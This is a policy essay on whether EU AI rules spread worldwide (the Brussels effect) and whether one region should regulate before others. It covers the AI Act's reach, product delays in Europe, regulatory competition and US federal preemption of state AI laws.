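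Separate versions cost most when they have to diverge early in development, a split that Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. A developer that needs different training data for Europe may have to train two models. Late changes are cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce Autopilot's capabilities in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere.

Following one region's strict rules everywhere is cheap when the work doesn't grow with the number of users, as with a risk assessment, but expensive when a rule requires people to supervise the system. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, and a company with staffing costs like that has a good reason to take them on only where the law requires it.

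### Do frontier models meet Bradford's conditions?

Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, targets that can't escape by moving, and products that are expensive to split into versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. At that share, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would earn $7.5 billion there. Hiring 50 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost less than 1% of that, so it would be foolish to leave Europe over a rule that required this. But a developer that stays in a market of this size may still find it worthwhile to withhold one product.

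The EU has limited capacity to enforce its rules, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. A developer that doesn't expect this unit to catch violations in Europe has little reason to comply there, and even less reason to follow the same rules in Brazil.

The EU's rules for frontier models are also not much stricter than some others. California already requires safety plans, and China can delay a model's launch. Where these rules overlap with the EU's, it is hard to attribute what developers do to the EU's rules. China also shows that strict rules in a large market don't always spread. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit that technology companies don't adopt China's stricter rules on online speech elsewhere because they want people to associate them with the values in EU rules. Another explanation is that most of them either make a separate product for China or don't sell there.

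Moving its headquarters wouldn't free a developer from the AI Act, but its European customers can switch suppliers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product management software and that other European companies are moving to Chinese models to save money. A developer that gives its model away may earn very little in Europe, so the threat of losing that market won't influence it much.

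Training a frontier model costs so much that developers want to avoid training a separate one for each region, but they can easily vary the filters, age checks and features around it by country. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, should therefore be stronger for rules about training and testing than for rules about the finished product.

### How the 2022 forecast has held up

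Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast when the AI Act was still a proposal and ChatGPT didn't exist. The table compares what they expected companies to do outside the EU with what has happened since.

| Part of the proposed Act | Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition | Probably no effect, since they mostly concern governments | No clear effect |
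| Ban on manipulation | Possible, if companies had to redesign recommendation algorithms | No sign of a worldwide redesign |
| High-risk products such as medical devices and machinery | Likely | Duties start in August 2028 |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Biometric identification and legal technology | Possible, if EU rules became the gold standard | Duties start in December 2027 |
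| Education, credit and government uses | Unlikely, since these markets are regional | Duties start in December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Most large Western developers have signed the EU's code |
| Telling users about AI and labelling its output | Likely for some | About 190 signatories to a separate code |

Half of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast can't be tested until the postponed duties start. Much of the rest is too cautious to be proved wrong, since "likely for some" would be right if just two companies behaved as predicted. But Siegmann and Anderljung did see that general-purpose models might matter, although the Commission's proposal had no specific duties for such models.

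Siegmann and Anderljung's best prediction was about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their platforms to rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung had decided not to study the DMA closely, but they suggested that it and a related law on online content might affect how big companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also expected much of both laws not to spread, because separate versions for Europe would be cheap and the forbidden behaviour would be profitable elsewhere. Apple's recent decisions fit this expectation well.

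### Who signed the EU's code, and does it apply worldwide?

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The later list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. It does not include Meta, which refused to sign, or the leading Chinese developers.

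The EU rewards companies for signing its code of practice for AI developers. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal.

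Meta did sign the code on labelling AI-generated content, Huxiu reports, so it doesn't reject EU codes on principle. It may find adding a label easier than meeting duties that cover how it develops models. Chinese model developers stayed out of the labelling code too, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among the signatories.

Nobody seems to have established whether the safety documents written for Europe or California apply worldwide. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the EU code. Testing probably does carry over to other regions, because customers in Lyon and Lagos get the same model, and a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon applies to both. Developers can limit incident reports and complaint procedures to the regions that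 require them.

Even worldwide testing would be weak evidence of a Brussels effect, in which European rules change what companies do elsewhere, because OpenAI and Anthropic had safety plans before either law required them. Researchers could at least check whether the finished products differ by sending the same dangerous requests from European and American accounts.

### Which AI products reached Europe late?

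The best evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by John Lidiard and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. The total seems to count EU and UK cases separately. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially for training on personal data, and images, audio and video had more problems than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on these models, so this finding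 could still change.

The delays have become less common, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. One possible reason is that regulators had by then explained how privacy law applies to language models. If so, unclear rules had contributed to the delays as much as strict ones. The UK has very similar privacy law but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of its rules.

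These attributions rely on public sources, which often means the company's own explanation. The table sets out some well-known cases.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Law blamed | Is there more than the company's word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | About four months | GDPR | Yes, the Irish regulator had raised concerns |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | 71 days | Unclear | Developers got access at the same time as Americans |
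| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | About nine months | GDPR | Yes, the Irish regulator was examining Meta's plans |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | About four weeks | GDPR or the AI Act | No, the cause was mostly press speculation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 | About five months | DMA | The Commission disputed that the law required it |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads, 2026 | No launch date | DMA | Partly, since Macs in the EU get it |
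| Google's Gemini Spark agent, 2026 | No launch date | None given | No |

The voice mode case shows how easily people blame the AI Act. Reports pointed to its ban on systems that infer emotions, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and schools. The ban also hadn't taken effect yet. Davies (2024) mentioned possible privacy concerns instead, and OpenAI announced the European launch on 22 October although the law hadn't changed.

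Apple blames the DMA for withholding Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, saying the law would make it give rival assistants the same access to a phone as its own. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* (2026) reports that the Commission rejected every proposal Apple made, including an 18-month rollout. The Commission gives a different account in its published answers, as Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) points out. Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) reported that talks were still stalled in early October.

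Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says that Europeans will get Siri AI on Macs, which supports Apple's claim that the DMA is the law responsible for the delay. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, but the DMA's platform duties cover iOS and iPadOS and not macOS. Apple still had a choice, because it could have opened the phone to rivals. It decided that this would be worse than leaving European customers without the feature on their phones.

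Google's choice of where to launch Gemini Spark, which does tasks on the web through a user's accounts, is harder to explain. Google launched it in more than 160 countries in July 2026 but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. The DMA and the AI Act can't explain the whole list, because neither applies in Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. All the excluded places have fairly strict privacy laws, but so do many of the countries that got Spark.

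Some European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to turn the public against the rules, according to CEPA, a think tank. Meta fits this suspicion best, since GovAI found that it delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the study. But Meta also had an unusually large amount of European personal data that it wanted to train on, which could also explain the delays. The pattern of delays can't show which explanation is right, though internal documents might.

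In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic switch off its best models, and Europeans lost access to them overnight. This was more abrupt than any barrier European rules created that year. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now threaten Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

### What have other governments copied?

Siegmann and Anderljung report that by 2022 six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted rules similar to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the right both to delete their data and to move it to another service. They expected the AI Act to be copied mainly by smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU, perhaps by some US states, but probably not by the US federal government.

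Other countries have roughly copied the EU's AI law, although most of their versions are lighter. South Korea's AI law has special duties for "high-impact" uses, much like the EU's high-risk category, but its fines are far smaller. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that came closer to the EU's law, with some banned uses and extra duties for high-risk ones.

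Colorado went furthest among US states with a 2024 law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses objected, the governor asked for changes, and legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 before any of it had taken effect.

California and New York didn't copy the EU's list of high-risk uses or its threshold for frontier models. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, while California, New York and South Korea use 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face extra duties in the EU but not in the other three jurisdictions. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, may have influenced these thresholds more than the EU's law did.

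Similar laws in two regions don't prove that one copied the other, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge, because governments may be responding to the same problem. China regulated generative AI before the EU did. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes the US moving towards mandatory evaluation of frontier models in May 2026 while the EU continued its own scrutiny of them. Both were probably reacting to the same models rather than to each other.

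Countries that copy a law also don't necessarily get the same effects. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which had led to few significant lawsuits even in Europe. A law that suits the EU may also suit a poorer country badly. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that the EU uses access to its market to spread rules to people who had no vote on them. This objection is fair when the EU makes its rules a condition of trade, but weaker when a parliament chooses to copy a law, because the parliament can change it.

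### The comparison with car emissions

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel described a similar process, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and over time other places raised their standards too. Vogel argued that large markets with strict environmental rules can set product standards that outside companies have to meet, and that strict rules sometimes help local companies, which then support the rules.

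For years, carmakers sold many cars in two versions, one that met California's emissions standards and one for the other 49 states. Federal law has let other states adopt California's standards since 1977, and as states did so, making separate versions became less worthwhile.

Suppose a carmaker spends an extra $100 million a year to keep a separate version for places without California's strict standard, and meeting that standard costs $50 a car. If it sells 3 million cars outside California, applying the standard to all of them would cost $150 million, so it keeps two versions. If states where half of those cars are sold then adopt the standard, applying it to the remaining 1.5 million costs only $75 million, and the carmaker switches to one version. When more governments adopt a strict rule, companies can therefore start following it even in places that never changed their law.

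The EU's influence on AI therefore depends partly on whether other jurisdictions adopt similar rules. If hiring software had to meet similar requirements in the EU, Brazil and several American states, a supplier would have less reason to keep a version with weaker safeguards for other markets. Colorado's retreat from such requirements made this overlap a little less likely.

### Did the EU's postponements weaken its influence?

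By postponing its duties for high-risk AI, the EU has almost certainly delayed any Brussels effect from them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave the changes final approval in June. Until the duties start, a supplier of hiring software has no EU-required practices to extend to its American customers. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish countries that imitate an EU law before its results are known from those that learn from the results. The second group will have to wait until at least 2028 to see whether the duties work.

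It is less clear whether the postponements persuaded other governments to back away from their own rules. Colorado delayed its law in August 2025, about three months before the Commission proposed a delay, so the same complaints about cost and unfinished standards probably influenced both. The EU didn't postpone its duties on frontier models, for which separate regional versions are least practical. It is also trying to spread its approach by negotiation. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections and is raising the issue at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

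Hiring software will be a better test of the Brussels effect than frontier models, because its suppliers had no worldwide safety plans before the EU law. Once the EU's requirements take effect, researchers could check whether a supplier gives an employer in Ohio the same documentation and human oversight tools as one in Munich. If it does, and no American law requires it, the Brussels effect is the most likely reason.

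## Should one region regulate before the others?

A region that regulates AI first protects its residents sooner, but it may write a bad rule, lose investment or provoke other governments. The case for going first is strongest when a rule prevents harm to the region's own residents and is easy to revise. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, since most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

### The case for going first

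If a rule would prevent 40 serious injuries a year, adopting it three years before everyone else prevents 120. This assumes that the rule works and that companies don't respond by withholding products that would have helped people. People can also die because a medical tool arrives a year late.

Other governments can learn from the first region's results. By 2028 or so, officials in Brazil could see whether the EU's duties on hiring software led to fairer decisions. But somebody has to measure that, and the first region bears the burden of the rules even if they turn out not to help.

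An early law can also become the template for later ones, which may then copy its mistakes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reports in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a draft federal bill took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. He also points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that gives only a cursory description of its practices, because the state can't realistically demand more.

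Finally, a large market gives a government influence over developers based elsewhere. If American companies want European customers, the EU can set conditions for the models they train. It has much less influence over a model that a developer uses only in its own offices in California.

### The case for waiting

The most common objection is that early rules fit the technology badly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, so legislators later had to add duties for general-purpose models. A poor fit matters less when a government can easily correct it.

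Take a rule that costs $100 million a year. There is a 60% chance that it suits the technology and prevents $200 million of harm a year, and a 40% chance that it prevents only $20 million. Over ten years, the expected net benefit is:

- $280 million if the region adopts the rule now and never changes it
- $480 million if it waits two years for another region's results and adopts the rule only if it worked there
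- $536 million if it adopts the rule now and repeals it after two years if it has failed

Regions that can repeal bad rules should therefore go first, and the rest should wait. But if every region waits, there are no results to learn from. Waiting can also make a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, governments know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, people depend on it.

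Another objection is that if each government that follows the first adds its own forms and definitions, developers have to comply with all of them. The best reply is that a good early law can reduce this problem, because later governments may copy it instead of writing their own.

The remaining objections are that the first region bears the costs while others share the benefits, and that other governments may retaliate.

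### When do governments compete to have weaker rules?

Regulatory competition means that governments adjust their laws to attract companies. New Jersey drew many large American corporations in the 1890s with permissive company law, then lost its lead to Delaware after Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened that law in 1913. A corporation could change its state of incorporation without moving any staff.

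Scholars still disagree about whether this competition made company law worse. William Cary argued in 1974 that it did, because managers choose the state where a company registers and prefer laws that favour them. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company registered in a state with bad laws, which gives managers a reason to choose a state with good ones.

This example shows when competition weakens safety rules. Two similar regions are each considering a rule that would cost it $40 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm, some at home and the rest in the other region. The table shows one region's yearly gain compared with neither region having the rule. If investment can move between the regions, a region that adopts the rule alone loses $30 million a year to the other.

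| Situation | Only this region is strict | Only the other region is strict | Both are strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment can move; half the harm is at home | −$20 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| Investment can't escape the rule; half the harm is at home | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Investment can't escape the rule; 30% of the harm is at home | −$10 million | $70 million | $60 million |

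The first row shows a race to the bottom: each region does better without the rule whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and both miss out on $60 million. In the second row, each region gains by adopting the rule even if the other doesn't. The AI Act is closer to this second case, because companies that sell in the EU can't escape it by moving.

The third row shows that regions can have too little reason to act even if no company can escape the rules, because each would rather let the other pay for safety. Harm to teenagers from chatbots falls mostly on the country that fails to prevent it, but a pandemic caused by misuse of a model would spread everywhere.

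The EU has about 5.5% of the world's population. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, of which the EU's share might be $550 million. The EU would gain if the rule cost it $400 million a year but lose if it cost $1 billion, even though the worldwide benefit would be ten times that cost.

Competition can also push standards up. A hospital may prefer a model that has passed demanding tests, so a region with respected rules can make its companies' products easier to sell. Developers that already do safety work may want the law to require it of their rivals. Both effects depend on whether customers or legislators can tell real safety work from paperwork.

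### Why the EU can lead cheaply on frontier models

American companies train most of the frontier models sold in Europe, so they bear most of the cost of the EU's rules for those models. Europeans get the protection and lose mainly if products arrive late or cost more. But the EU's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, fall on thousands of European companies, including start-ups with little money to spare. On cost alone, the EU therefore has a better case for regulating before other regions on frontier models than on hiring software.

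The disadvantage is that rules whose costs fall mainly on American companies look like protectionism to Washington. In February 2025, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In August, he threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that kept such measures. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral as one possible target.

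These threats were mostly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on competition and online content, not the AI Act. But they matter for AI because retaliation could easily cost more than the rules do. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade didn't change, an extra tariff of one percentage point would come to about €5 billion a year, though American buyers would pay part of it. That is more than the upper estimate in the Commission's study for the AI Act's total cost over five years.

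The EU has backed down before. In 2012 it began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress let the US government forbid American airlines from complying. Within a year the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

The best argument for resisting trade pressure is that concessions may not end it. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The talks resumed, but about a month later he raised tariffs on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. The EU also has a law that lets it respond to economic coercion with its own restrictions, including on services, which American companies sell to Europe in large quantities.

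### Did the EU simplify its AI law or retreat?

Supporters of the AI Act's simplification argued that companies couldn't sensibly comply with the high-risk duties in August 2026, because the technical standards explaining how weren't ready. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. More than 100 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

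The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, since companies mostly end up paying legal fees when nobody knows how to meet a duty. But companies that prepared early spent money sooner than they had to, while those that waited gained up to 16 months. If companies expect the EU to postpone its next deadline as well, fewer will prepare for it.

American pressure probably wasn't the main cause, because European companies wanted the delay and would benefit from it. That pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to listen to them.

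The debate has since moved to enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, the open letter that called for checks on developers' claims also says that fully enforcing the frontier rules would benefit European companies. This is plausible for companies that want to build on safer models, but the letter's signatories already favour strict rules.

### The EU's push for global rules

Regulating first would be less risky for the EU if other regions followed. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes Trump's weaker position after the November 2026 midterms and a voter backlash against technology companies will make a global agreement on AI more likely. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees the new Congress as an opportunity for talks on global rules, but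 expects them to take time.

An international agreement that includes the United States may take longer than the EU hopes, because the president negotiates for the country and Trump's term runs until January 2029. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Cooperation on narrow problems, such as sharing information about cross-border incidents, would be a more realistic aim for the next two years. The open letter's signatories want the more ambitious international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

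### Should Congress override the states?

American states face a similar choice. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying experiments without risk to the rest of the country. A state can experiment with AI rules, but the effects are harder to confine to that state. If California makes developers change how they train a model, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they didn't elect California's legislature.

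Opponents of state laws complain of a patchwork, but the size of this problem depends on how much the laws differ and whom they cover. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as substantially identical, so one safety plan should largely satisfy all three. If all 50 states required different reports costing $100,000 each, the $5 million total would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but two and a half times the revenue of a start-up with $2 million. The objection is therefore much stronger for rules on ordinary AI products than for rules on frontier models.

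Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would end the patchwork of state laws. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. House Republican leaders considered another attempt that November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). The table shows the main attempts since then.

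| Attempt | State laws affected | What would replace them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers onerous | Nothing | No court has struck down a state law as a result |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Laws that conflict with federal rules, such as Colorado's | Existing federal law | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits | Discussion draft |
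| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties in the same areas | In the House, with a rewrite under way |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unclear extent | A duty of care and a federal power to block releases | No published text |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump used the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) to pressure states instead. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation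 is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Opponents of an AI law can get it changed without winning in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado businesses had been asking for changes long before they were filed.

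### What would states get in return?

The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state AI laws for three years but offers substantial federal rules in exchange. Large frontier developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A year-long breach could therefore cost up to $365 million, far above California's ceiling of $1 million per violation. Federal officials could also set minimum standards for safety plans and license auditors.

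Bullock thinks this last power is important. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. He doubts Illinois has the staff and expertise to prevent that, whereas a federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. He still considers the draft harmful overall, because it would override too much.

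The problem is the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effects as well as its wording. If a state required chatbots to be safe for children, and developers could comply only by retraining their models, a court might treat the law as regulating development. The draft would also stop states from passing stronger laws on development from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater. Ordinary negligence law would still apply, because the draft exempts generally applicable laws.

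Whether replacing state laws with a federal law is worthwhile depends on how well the federal law is enforced. Suppose the state laws would prevent 50 of every 100 serious incidents, while the federal law would prevent 80 if officials enforced it well but only 10 if they didn't. The replacement would reduce harm on average only if the chance of good enforcement were above about 57%. Bullock notes that Lutnick, whose department would run much of the federal system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

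The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would leave states free to regulate how companies use AI and to protect minors. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, went further by proposing "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This removes the danger of weak federal enforcement but brings back some of the patchwork of state laws. Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, one state might make developers publish their full test results, while another might keep them secret to avoid helping attackers.

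The Senate draft would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the federal government block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No state has a comparable power. But the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and the talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). There has been no sign of an agreed text since.

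None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so a federal law that allows stronger state rules is more likely than one that overrides state rules and puts little in their place. Trump could still veto a law that allows stronger state rules.

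### Ways to go first with less risk

Review dates address the objection that early rules fit badly. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the law regularly and lets it update the computing threshold for the riskiest models without new legislation. But a review can end in a report that nobody acts on. A sunset clause is stronger because the rule expires unless legislators renew it, though a useful rule can then lapse through neglect or deadlock. A government could reduce that risk by putting sunset clauses only on technical details, such as thresholds and reporting forms, and making the basic duty to test permanent.

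A region can avoid bearing the costs of regulation alone by imposing duties that start only when other places adopt similar ones. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, but it would take effect only if four other states passed similar laws and the north-eastern states with such laws had more than 20 million people between them. These conditions were not met, so the law never took effect.

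Vermont, with little more than 600,000 people, set no such condition. By the time its labelling law took effect in July 2016, several large food companies had decided to label their products nationwide. Congress overrode the law within a month with a national standard that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. Vermont therefore got national action, though in a weaker form than it wanted. Connecticut's approach avoided the risk but changed nothing.

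A government regulating AI could immediately impose the duties that cost developers little, and make only the expensive ones conditional on other governments adopting them too. For example, the EU might require testing and incident reports now, but agree to limit the training of especially dangerous models only if the United States and China did the same.

Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own law but accepts proof of compliance with another's, which reduces the burden of differing rules. Since 2019 the EU and the United States have relied on each other's factory inspections for many human medicines, which spares companies a second inspection. AI regulators could similarly accept the same safety test or incident report. Developers might then choose the most lenient regulator whose approval counts, so governments should recognise only regulators that check compliance about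 as carefully as they do.

Of these options, only international agreement deals with all the disadvantages of acting alone, including retaliation. It is also the slowest, and countries may accept only a weak version. Four years after the EU suspended its airline charge, governments agreed on a global scheme, but it makes airlines offset only their emissions above a baseline.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer was much more successful. The United States had already banned most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals in 1978. Members of the protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members of an AI agreement could restrict access to advanced chips in the same way, but checking what AI models a country was training would be much harder than checking whether it was shipping a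 chemical.
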